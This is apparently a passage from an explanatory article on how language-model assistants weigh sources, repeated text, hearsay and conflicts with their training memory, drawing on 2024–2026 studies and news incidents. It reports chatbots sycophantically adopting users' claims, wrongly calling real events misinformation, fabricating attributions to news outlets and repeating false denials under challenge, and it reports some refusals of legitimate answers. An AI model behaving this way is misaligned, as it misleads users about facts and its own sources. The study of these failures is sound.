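This is only partly because models don't know how reliable the sites are. When the researchers asked models to rate each site's reliability, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores. But the models made limited use of their own ratings. Even after a model had rated a site, its rating had a correlation of only 0.46 with the change in its answer.

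The models can be partly defended because the researchers attached figures to sites at random, so a reliable site was as likely as an unreliable one to carry a wildly wrong number. A model that identified the number as absurd could reasonably ignore the site's reputation, or treat it as unlikely that the site had ever published the number. The researchers tested this second explanation on two models by presenting the figure as a search result instead of as the user's claim, and the results were similar. The defence also doesn't explain why popularity had more influence than reliability.

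Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found much clearer preferences among 13 smaller models whose weights anyone can download. They showed each model two tables that conflicted on one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person, and labelled the tables with invented sources. Because everything was fictional, the models could not have memorised the right answer. The researchers then measured how much the labels changed the probability of choosing each answer.

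Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All of them also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

The two studies are compatible. The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment could tell a newspaper from a social media account, but every source in the larger study was a news site. An assistant may therefore give a newspaper more weight than an anonymous user and still fail to distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one. In the case of the senator's quote, if trust in the site were 95% instead of 80%, a single report would raise the claim's probability to about 90% instead of 67%.

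### Repetition can outweigh a better source

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repeating a table could overturn the preference for institutions. They showed models one table from a government agency and two copies of a conflicting table from a social media user. Both copies carried the same user's name, so the second added no new source. All 13 models now favoured the social media user's version, and the repetition shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points.

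When two social media users each had an identical table, the shift was 34 points, only slightly larger. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was just 6 points, and the models still favored the government's version. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people it was attributed to.

On Bovens and Hartmann's account, a claim should gain no weight when the same user repeats it. A second user making the same claim could add a lot of weight or none, depending on whether that person had independent knowledge. The models nearly reversed this, giving great weight to repetition and little to another user's name.

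These models were small by current standards and had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Most still usually picked a side when they were given the option to say that the question couldn't be answered. Larger models that reason before answering may do better, but the experiment is a strong reason for caution with search results, which often contain the same text many times.

### "Someone said that"

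Many claims reach an assistant without a named source. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used short descriptions of everyday scenes to test how much this matters. A model estimated the probability that a statement about the scene was true, then received a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The new sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

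Jhang tested 15 setups, each a model run in a particular way. When the new sentence was stated as fact, estimates moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. Attributing the same sentence to "someone" reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 setups, by between 2 and 9 points:

| Model | Movement when stated as fact | Reduction when "someone said" it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 5.4 points |
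| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 points | 4.1 points |

In these three models, an anonymous report therefore had roughly 80% to 85% of the effect of a stated fact. In the seven setups that used local models or coding tools, the rumour wording also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of such moves rose from 7.9% to 12.5%.

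Jhang makes no claim about how large the reduction should be, because the scenes have no correct probabilities. A small reduction may be reasonable. Someone who mentions that a man in a picture is waiting for a bus has little reason to make it up, so *a* is tiny and even a stranger's word is good evidence. People have much more reason to invent a senator's reversal, so an assistant that applied the same small reduction there would believe far too many rumours.

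### Stated track records and the user's own word

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models how reliable a source was. Sycophancy here means giving way to a user's false belief. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. In one version, the endorsement came from an independent source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

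That is the right direction, and Laplace's formula gives an idea of the right amount. The questions have up to ten options. If a source's errors are spread evenly over nine wrong options, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 at 20% accuracy, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested answer 5%, so the odds for the suggestion are 1 to 18. A source with 20% accuracy raises those odds to 1 to 8, and one with 50% accuracy raises them to 1 to 2, so in both cases the model should keep its answer. A source with 90% accuracy makes the suggestion 4.5 times as likely as the model's own answer, so the model should switch. Adopting a wrong answer from an accurate source can therefore be reasonable.

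When the user endorsed one wrong answer and a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, endorsed another, models that changed their answers switched to the source's more often. But an unsupported claim from the user influenced the models more than the same claim from an unnamed third party. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, so a tendency to please the user doesn't seem to explain the effect.

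More worryingly, most models were swayed nearly as much when a user reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer as when they received the result from the tool itself. An assistant could make the same mistake if a user wrote that a major newspaper had confirmed the senator's quote. If the newspaper deserves 95% trust and there is an 80% chance that the user described its story correctly, the user's report is only 76% reliable.

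Some models reject most suggestions, even from credible sources. On a mixed set of questions, where half the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the good corrections. A model like that would reject many false out-of-character claims, but also many true ones.

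### A quote copied across many pages

Suppose an anonymous page reports that the senator has called for reactors, and that trust in the page is only 10%. An unreliable page of this kind would run the story 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 3.2, and the claim's probability rises from 0.5% to 1.6%. Other pages then copy the story without checking it. The correct answer remains 1.6%, but an assistant that treated every page as independent would reach very different conclusions:

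| Pages with the quote | Correct belief | Belief if each page counts as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 64% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 99.8% |

With ten pages, the mistake would also raise the assistant's trust in the anonymous page from 10% to about 69%, so the assistant would be more likely to believe the next made-up claim on that page.

The way models respond to repetition is therefore the most dangerous of these departures when a quote has been widely copied. Their preference for popular sources makes it worse, because a quote that spreads widely will probably reach some popular pages, where it is still only a copy. Models discount hearsay only mildly, which offers little protection, and the discount may disappear if someone reposts the story without the words "according to an anonymous page". Their weak attention to reliability also does harm when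 one careful outlet has checked the quote and found it false but twenty copies still carry it.

Researchers have tried several instructions that might help:

| Instruction to the model | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the source's reliability before answering again | Ashkinaze and colleagues | Reliable sites had more influence, but the correlation was still only 0.09 |
| Weigh the new evidence by the source's reliability | Ashkinaze and colleagues | Reliable sites had more influence, but models changed their answers too much and abandoned more correct ones |
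| Check whether the original answer was right | Ashkinaze and colleagues | Models kept more of their correct answers |
| Assess who supports each answer and ignore simple repetition | Schuster and colleagues | Repetition had less effect, but usually still too much to restore the original preferences |
| Avoid deferring to the user | Shapira and colleagues | Models deferred less to users and also less to credible sources |

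Checking the original answer is risky for news about people, because the model may be checking it against an outdated record. Asking the model to sound more or less certain doesn't replace weighing the source either. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that more credible evidence raised the models' stated confidence but didn't always make their answers more accurate.

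Training can do more than instructions alone. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell by up to 79%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources. The improvement carried over to kinds of sources not in the training data.

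The software around a model could also group copies together before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues warn that this is harder with real pages than with identical tables, and that it should take account of who is speaking. Two reporters in the same hall may publish the same sentence because both heard the senator say it, and merging their stories would discard real corroboration. The software should therefore try to trace each page's information to its original source, and the model should count those sources instead of the pages. If all ten pages trace back to the anonymous one, the assistant has a single weak report and can tell the user so.

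## What do models say when they rely on memory alone?

An assistant that reads no source can only compare a claim with what its model learned in training. If the model learned nothing about an event, the accurate answer is that the assistant has no record of it. In several documented cases, chatbots instead told users that a real event had not happened, and sometimes that the users had fallen for misinformation.

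### "That didn't happen"

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why. Claude and Google's Gemini answered the question, but ChatGPT and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, denied that the raid had happened.

ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes more of the reply, which blamed the user's supposed confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records", and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which had no bearing on whether he was captured in January. It added that any sensational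 claims the user was seeing "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events".

WIRED called the denials "expected behavior" because of the models' training cutoffs. That version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question, and the Tow Center called its failure to search on a plain question about current events a "product defect".

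The retest shows that the cutoff alone can't explain the denial, and so do the answers from Claude and Gemini on the first morning, since their models had cutoffs too. But other things may also have changed besides the decision to search. Far more pages about the raid existed by 5 January, and Marcus, who got correct answers within a couple of hours of the first failure, suspected that OpenAI had already patched it.

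Another test on 5 January makes inconsistent searching a more likely explanation. In Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), a journalist describes asking ChatGPT whether Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles but treated the capture as speculative. When the journalist later asked whether the operation was legal, ChatGPT replied that Trump was not the sitting president and that the event was fictitious. It probably searched for the first answer and relied on memory for the second.

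A Perplexity spokesman gave WIRED a different explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to it. If the system flagged the question because it sounded strange, it checked a true event less carefully even though the strangeness was the best reason to check it.

WIRED's description is fair for a language model on its own, and the Tow Center's is fair for a product marketed as able to search. But a chatbot doesn't have to tell the user that the news is misinformation just because it has a training cutoff or didn't search.

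### Earlier and later denials

Chatbots had made similar mistakes after a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania on 13 July 2024. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) reports that five hours later, ChatGPT still said there had been no assassination attempt and called the rumours misinformation. Perplexity replied that there were no reports of anyone being shot, although the same answer contained accurate information about the incident. When Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race eight days later, most popular chatbots denied it or declined to answer during the first hour. Microsoft's Copilot answered direct questions about it correctly almost at once.

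Meta had tried to prevent such errors by programming its assistant to give a generic reply instead of discussing the shooting. In the company's own account, *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024) explained that Meta did this because so much early information was wrong, including many false claims that nobody had tried to kill Trump. In a small number of cases, the assistant still asserted that the event had not happened. Kaplan also acknowledged that the refusals could look like political bias and that Meta should have updated the answers sooner.

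In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, told several users on X that Mark Carney "has never been Prime Minister" of Canada. Carney had held the post since March. When users objected, Grok replied, "My previous response is accurate." It changed its answer only after several more prompts, according to rdnewsNOW's *Fact File* (2025). *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists November 2024 as the cutoff for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If that version wrote the replies, its training data ended four months before Carney took office.

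Grok's instructions may have made things worse. A version that xAI published on 17 November 2025, around the time of the Carney replies, includes the sentence "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." A model that followed this literally could treat its year-old information about Canadian politics as current. But Suzgun and colleagues warn that xAI uses different instructions in different places and that nobody can tell from the published text how much they affect the answers.

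The errors after the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, are harder to blame on memory. A gunman shot Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) records that Perplexity's account on X told a user the next day that Kirk was "still alive". Grok replied to posts containing the real video by calling it edited or staged satire. Futurism reported that Grok then acknowledged Kirk's death, citing official statements, but later reversed itself again, writing that "no credible reports confirm his death" and that Fox, CNN and The New York Times "show no such event".

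There is good reason to doubt that this last statement came from a search, although it sounds as if it did. In another reply, Grok named a retired banker in Toronto as the suspected killer and attributed this to verified reports from the same three outlets, none of which had reported it. Grok had denied a true story in one reply and confirmed a false one in the other, so its statements about the outlets' coverage were poor evidence of what they had published.

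These mistakes continued into 2026. In February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) began asking several chatbots about viral claims. Grok told it that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said Britain had "lost its moral compass". He had not said this. After Full Fact published a correction, Grok withdrew the quote but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. In most of the 39 errors from the first five months, chatbots accepted something false, such as treating AI-generated pictures as real, so denying something true is only one of the ways they get the news wrong.

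### Old quotes from Joe Biden

A model can also deny things that happened decades before its cutoff. In *ChatGPT Experiments*, the GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, asked an early version of ChatGPT whether Joe Biden had said various things. It confirmed short, much-repeated quotes, such as "I still believe it's a gateway drug", about marijuana. When GDELT added "just like cocaine", it replied that it had no reliable evidence for the quote. It also recognised Trump's promise to build a wall when GDELT attributed it to Biden.

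ChatGPT did badly on longer quotes that a web search would easily find but that fewer pages repeat. It suggested that an old quote, in which Biden rejected giving Black Americans a head start to make up for centuries of oppression, might be inaccurate or out of context. Biden also said that President Roosevelt "clearly had the right" to send Congress a proposal to pack the Supreme Court. Asked about this quote several times, ChatGPT once denied that Biden said it and otherwise replied that it "couldn't find any evidence" that he had. The more cautious reply was also misleading, because ChatGPT was answering from memory and had not looked anywhere.

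ChatGPT's account of Biden's general position changed too. It said in one reply that he had expressed support for court packing and in another that he had expressed opposition. An assistant that judges a quote by the speaker's record needs to recall that record reliably, and ChatGPT couldn't. When the testers insisted, without giving any evidence, that Biden had made the remark about Roosevelt, ChatGPT apologised, and it confirmed the quote when they asked again.

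A further test in the GDELT Project's *ChatGPT Experiments* showed that changing the named source of a claim could change ChatGPT's answer. The testers supplied a summary of an American television news broadcast and asked what the presenter Robin Roberts had done in New Zealand. ChatGPT correctly answered that she had taken a sky jump. They then added a sentence attributing the summary to a particular person. ChatGPT still answered the question when that person was Roberts herself or the CNN presenter Wolf Blitzer. When it was Trump, ChatGPT called the information "false and fabricated" in one of its four replies, and it also denied any record of the jump.

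Biden's name also produced the verdict "false" both times the GDELT Project tried it, although the project presents this as a special distrust of Trump. A simpler explanation is that presidents do not usually deliver news reports. ChatGPT seems to have treated the attribution as implausible and then treated the events as doubtful too, although they were real.

These tests are old (the summary mentions the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early February 2023), and each question had only a few replies. They clearly illustrate the mistakes but can't show how often current models make them.

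### When is having no record evidence?

As with a search that finds nothing, the weight of a gap in memory depends on the chance that the model would remember the event if it had happened. Call that chance *m*. If the claim is true, the model has no record of it with probability 1 − *m*. If the claim is false, there is usually nothing to remember, so the model is almost certain to have no record. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

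P(no record | true) / P(no record | false) ≈ 1 − *m*

Suppose that a user's report has brought a claim to even odds before the assistant takes the gap into account. The values of *m* here are illustrative:

| Claim | Chance that the model would remember it if true | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign troops captured a president after the cutoff | 0% | 1 | 50% |
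| A senator made a remark to a committee in 1975 | 5% | 0.95 | 49% |
| A minister resigned a month before the cutoff | 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Foreign troops captured a president ten years before the cutoff | 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

The first and last rows describe the same kind of event. If a user had asked ChatGPT why US forces captured a Venezuelan president in 2016, "That didn't happen" would have been a good answer. If that raid had happened, thousands of books and articles would have mentioned it, and a model trained on them would almost certainly have learned of it. The same answer was unjustified in January 2026, because no document in the training data could have described the event.

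Memory can still supply a prior for something after the cutoff. In Carney's case the relevant memory was that somebody else was prime minister in late 2024. Suppose that one country in five changes its leader in a given year, and that users are 50 times as likely to mention a new leader if there is one as if there isn't. A year after the cutoff, the odds that Canada has a new prime minister are:

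1/4 × 50 = 12.5, which is a probability of about 93%

Even if Grok remembered the previous prime minister perfectly, it had good reason to believe its users. Its lack of any record of Carney in office should have carried no weight.

A model's failure to recall the 1975 remark is almost no evidence against it, even though the model's training data cover the period. Biden spent 36 years in the Senate and made thousands of statements there, most of which were rarely quoted. A model could forget nearly all of them and still appear to know his career well. If the anonymous page from earlier sections carried an old, obscure quote from the anti-nuclear senator, a model's failure to recall it would lower its probability only from 13.1% to 12.5%.

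The calculation assumes that a false claim leaves no trace, which is wrong for famous hoaxes because fact-checkers write about them. If a model would probably have remembered a hoax as a hoax, having no record of the claim is weaker evidence of whether the claim is true.

### Would the model have known?

An assistant has to estimate *m* for each claim, and the official cutoff is only a rough guide. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year? (2026)* tested OLMo 2, a family of open models with training data up to about 2023, on facts that change with recurring events, such as who holds a sporting title. The base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, gave the answer that was current at the cutoff for only 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. Versions with some assistant training declined to answer 54% of the time, and the answers they did give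 were closer to the cutoff.

Part of the reason may be that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains little about the last months before a cutoff. Large commercial models probably do better, but the drop in *m* is likely to be gradual for them too. If a model has no memory of something from the final year before its cutoff, that is weaker evidence than if the event were five years older.

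A model also can't tell from memory how much time has passed since then, so the software has to supply the date. The gap is often long even for a new product. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, according to the list by Suzgun and colleagues, so it was already ten months out of date at release.

Asking the model whether it would have known about an event may not help. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know (2026)* used 2,226 facts to compare what GPT-5 and three other leading models could answer with what they claimed to know. As its title indicates, the two differ. A model may claim knowledge it lacks or disclaim knowledge it has, so an assistant should base *m* on how widely, and when, people would have written about the event, not on the model's confidence.

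### Stale memory, a missed search or a habit of denial?

A false denial can have several causes, and the cases differ in which ones they reveal.

The best evidence of stale memory comes from Claude. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the two models before each conversation. The Opus 4.6 instructions stated that Trump was the current president and gave the date of his 2025 inauguration. Willison explains that without this statement the model would deny that Trump was president, because its training data ended too early and included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the statement for Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026.

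For years, a statement that Trump was the rightful president usually repeated the false claim that he had won the 2020 election, so a model trained on text from those years would treat such statements as probably false. That was reasonable in 2022 but misleading by 2026, when he was president again. Similarly, if opponents had often spread fake quotes in which the anti-nuclear senator praised reactors, a model might treat a real change of position as another fake.

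The Maduro case is the best evidence of a failure to search, since the right answer was available and ChatGPT found it another time. The Carney replies fit both explanations, because Grok's memory of who held the office was probably out of date and a search would have corrected it within seconds.

Neither of these causes fully explains why chatbots describe unfamiliar news as satire or misinformation. Someone returning from six months at sea would not know about Maduro's capture either, but would be unlikely to call the report fake news. Models may have learned the habit from fact-checking articles, where a correction often follows a startling claim, or from training that rewards them for challenging false premises, though both explanations are guesses. Grok's replies about Kirk show the habit most clearly, because Grok had acknowledged his death before it called the reports satirical. Grok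 was also responding to posts with a video attached, so its replies are partly examples of a model doubting a true report it has read.

Anthropic seems to have tried to correct the habit. PromptLayer, a company that makes tools for managing instructions to models, summarises a change in late 2024 that told Claude not to call events unverified, rumoured or inaccurate. Suzgun and colleagues quote later instructions that tell Claude to let users know it "often can't know either way" about events after its cutoff. These instructions stop the model from making accusations because of gaps in its memory, though they don't fill those gaps.

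### Deciding whether to search

Chatbots are much less accurate on recent news when they can't search the web. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six commercial chatbots multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published that day. When they repeated the American and Canadian questions with web search switched off, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still got 51% to 61% right without search, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Grok 4, which had been nearly perfect with search, lost the most accuracy.

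Companies don't search for every question because searching costs money and delays the answer. As CJR explains, automatic routing systems use signals in the question and its context to decide whether to search, and the companies don't disclose how. A router that searches only when the model is unsure would probably not search for the Maduro question, just as it would not search for one about Jensen Huang's job at Nvidia.

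A better signal would be a conflict between the user's question and the model's memory. The question "Why did US forces capture Maduro?" presupposes an event the model has no record of. Either the user is mistaken or the model is out of date, and it takes a search to find out which. A sensible rule would therefore be to search before denying anything that could have happened after the cutoff. Such conflicts probably arise in a small share of conversations, so the rule should add few searches.

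The rule should cover old and obscure claims too. The passage about Roosevelt that ChatGPT denied was decades old, and the GDELT Project notes that a web search would easily have found it. A router that triggers a search only for questions that seem to involve recent news would have had the model answer from memory.

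## What do models say when a text reports the surprising thing?

A search helps only if the model accepts what it finds. Suppose ChatGPT had looked up the raid on Caracas and found a news report that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. The report would have contradicted what it had learned in training about who governed Venezuela, and ChatGPT would have had to choose between the two. Researchers study such choices by changing a fact in a document and giving the document to a model.

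### Doubt that grows with the surprise

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six leading models of the time on 1,294 questions. The researchers asked each question first without a document and then with one, and in most of the documents they had changed the answer. They might divide a number by ten or multiply it by ten. They might also change a name slightly, from Bob Green to Rob Greene, or absurdly, to Blob Lawnface.

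When GPT-4o had been right and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When the models had been wrong and the document was right, both took the document's answer about 90% of the time.

The models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory; the correct answer was 30 mg. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

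A more recent model showed the same pattern. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from memory and gave it a passage as a distraction. It was right 89% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 34% when the passage contradicted its memory plausibly, and 72% when the contradiction was implausible. In one example, a plausible passage attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

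This is a measurable form of consistency-based scepticism. The worse a text fits what the model learned in training, the less likely the model is to accept it. This scepticism works well in these tests because the researchers made the implausible documents by falsifying real ones. It would also work well for real drug doses, since a misplaced decimal point is far more common than a tenfold change in medical practice.

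Public life is different, because a true report that the anti-nuclear senator has changed sides would be about as far from the model's memory as any report on the subject could be. A made-up report of the same change would be just as far from it, so the model can't use that distance to tell news from error.

Extra doubt can make a model reject correct documents. Wu and colleagues tested a correction that let a model keep its own answer if it had been relatively more confident without the document. In cases where only the model or only the document was right, the correction reduced how often GPT-4o followed a wrong document from 30% to 11% of cases, but increased how often it ignored a right one from 2% to 8.5%. Total mistakes fell because the document was wrong in about half of these cases. If the document were wrong in only 5% of them, the same correction would raise the total rate of these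 mistakes from about 7% to 17%.

How well a text is written also affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies that seemed to disagree. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, models read fluent passages supporting a wrong answer and followed them 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. But fluency is a poor sign of truth, as the *Question Time* imitations showed.

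### True and false accounts of the same event

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested both kinds of mistake on news events. For each of 3,629 questions, a model wrote three passages of similar length: one supporting the true answer, one supporting a planted false answer, and one containing no answer. About half of the questions were about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training cutoffs. The rest were about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

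The models could not search, and the passages named no source. The basic prompt, Baseline, warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge. If the two conflicted, the model was to give the answer it believed correct.

| Model | Planted answers adopted, before cutoff | True passages used correctly, before cutoff | Planted answers adopted, after cutoff | True passages used correctly, after cutoff |
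|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 77% | 93% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 84% | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 92% | 92% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 72% | 72% |

On events before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 was about twice as likely to accept a true passage as a false one. On later events, all six models accepted true and false passages about equally often. The likelihood ratios for these later events (each model's acceptance rate for true passages divided by its rate for false ones) were between 0.89 and 1.07, so a model's acceptance of a passage was almost no evidence that the passage was true.

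The models could often tell whether a passage answered the question, but not whether the passage was true. When a passage about a later event lacked the answer, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 60% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81%.

The models also had little else to go on, since without a passage they could answer only 1% to 10% of the questions about later events. The prompt required a bare answer, so a model could not write "according to this passage", as a good assistant probably would have. The planted answers were also plausible. For a question about whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, the planted answer was Julian Castro instead of Xavier Becerra. Models are less likely to accept implausible texts, so they would probably adopt fewer false claims that were out of character. The models tested are also much less capable than current ones.

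### Checking a text and ranking it

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt called Verify, which told the model to check whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent, and to decline to answer if it wasn't. But the prompt also told it to "use the context as the primary basis for your decision".

The first instruction is to look for faults in the passage, and the second is about which source to follow if the passage and the model's memory disagree. A well-written lie can be relevant, sufficient and consistent, so it passes the check and then ranks above the model's memory.

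Verify made all five models tested adopt more planted answers about events before the cutoff. The rate rose from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1 and from 34% to 87% for o4-mini. Most of the new mistakes were on questions the models had answered correctly under Baseline. For example, o4-mini answered the question about Biden's nominee correctly under Baseline but gave Castro's name under Verify.

Verify also made models reject true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on them fell from 92% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. o4-mini made both mistakes on a question about which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar, two Republican members of Congress, had tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, it declined to answer when the passage gave the right name but accepted a false name when the passage gave one.

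On later events, Verify reduced false acceptance in three of the six models, hardly changed it in two, and increased it in o4-mini. The reductions came mainly from models declining to answer, which meant they also gave fewer true answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted planted answers 11 percentage points less often, but it also used true passages correctly 16 points less often.

To separate the two instructions, Lai and Huang ran a prompt that ranked the passage first without asking for a check. They used the 902 most recent questions:

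| Model | Baseline | Passage ranked first, no check | Verify (ranked first, with a check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 97% | 96% |

The figures are the share of planted answers that the models adopted. Ranking the passage first raised that share in all five models tested this way, and switching from that condition to Verify lowered it in all five. Whether Verify did better or worse than Baseline depended on which effect was larger. The prompts also differ in wording, which may have affected the results.

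A prompt with the opposite ranking, which warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first, worked very well on old events. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy on true passages stayed within one percentage point of Baseline. It helped much less on the 902 recent questions, where o4-mini still adopted 75% of the planted answers.

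That prompt would be dangerous for news about people. It told the model that if the passage contradicted its knowledge, "the context is likely wrong". A model that followed it would reject a true report that the senator had changed sides. Lai and Huang do not report separate results for true passages that contradict an outdated memory, so their results can't show how often a model would make this mistake.

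### Why no fixed rule works everywhere

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give a mathematical reason why such instructions succeed in one place and fail in another. They award one point for a right answer, subtract one for a wrong answer, and give nothing for declining to answer. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it earns on average:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

With this scoring, the model should answer only if *q* is above 50%. A heavier penalty for mistakes would raise that threshold.

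Now let π be the share of texts that are right in the setting where the assistant works. A fixed rule ignores π. Examples are "always follow the text", "always trust memory" and "follow the text unless it is very surprising". Any such rule has one average score on right texts, S(1), and another on wrong texts, S(0). Its overall score is a mixture of the two:

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

This is a straight line when plotted against π. The argument assumes that right texts are similar across settings, as are wrong texts, so only their shares change.

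An assistant that knew π could pick whichever rule scores best at that share. The best attainable score therefore follows the upper edge of all the lines. That edge is convex, meaning that it may bend upwards but never downwards, and no fixed rule can rise above it. A simple illustration uses a model whose memory is right 60% of the time:

| Share of texts that are right | Always follow the text | Always trust memory | Pick the better rule for that share |
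|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A company that tested its assistant only on reliable news would choose to have it follow the text. The assistant would then do badly when users pasted in rumours.

The size of a disagreement between a text and an assistant's memory may not show which is wrong. Many measures of disagreement are symmetric, which means they give the same value if the two sides swap places. For example, "supports reactors" is as far from "opposes reactors" when the memory is out of date as when the text is false. If the measure is equally likely to take any given value in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Pham and Tran prove that no rule based on such a measure can beat the best rule that ignores it. A large disagreement helps only if the assistant also knows how each side tends to be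 wrong, as with the misplaced decimal point in a drug dose.

The test used AdaCAD, an existing method that gives the text more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. Consistency-based scepticism uses the same signal in the opposite way. With a small Llama model and wrong texts, the measure of disagreement averaged 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In 267 cases where the model knew the answer and the text was wrong, the model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD. Without AdaCAD, it did so 20% of the time, because it more often declined to answer.

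The straight lines also appeared in practice. Pham and Tran built a set of questions in which they changed only the supporting facts. They scored each method by its right answers minus its wrong answers per 100 questions. With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that followed the text or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right, and between −57 and −74 when the key fact was wrong. None of the 13 existing methods did well in both cases.

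Their own system first has the model write down what it knows about the facts in the text. It does this six times and treats statements that recur as more reliable. It then keeps the text's answer and the remembered answer side by side, estimates a probability for each, and adjusts the text's answer to the share of right texts that the user expects:

new odds = old odds × (odds that a text is right here) / (odds that a text was right in training)

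Suppose one text in four was right in training and the system gives the text's answer a probability of 40%, so it would not give that answer. With the same question and text in a setting where three texts in four are right, the odds rise from 2/3 to 6 and the probability becomes 86%, so the system should give the answer.

On questions that the Qwen model could answer unaided, it was right only 8% of the time after reading a wrong text in the ordinary way, but 67% of the time when it wrote down its knowledge first. The whole system scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method.

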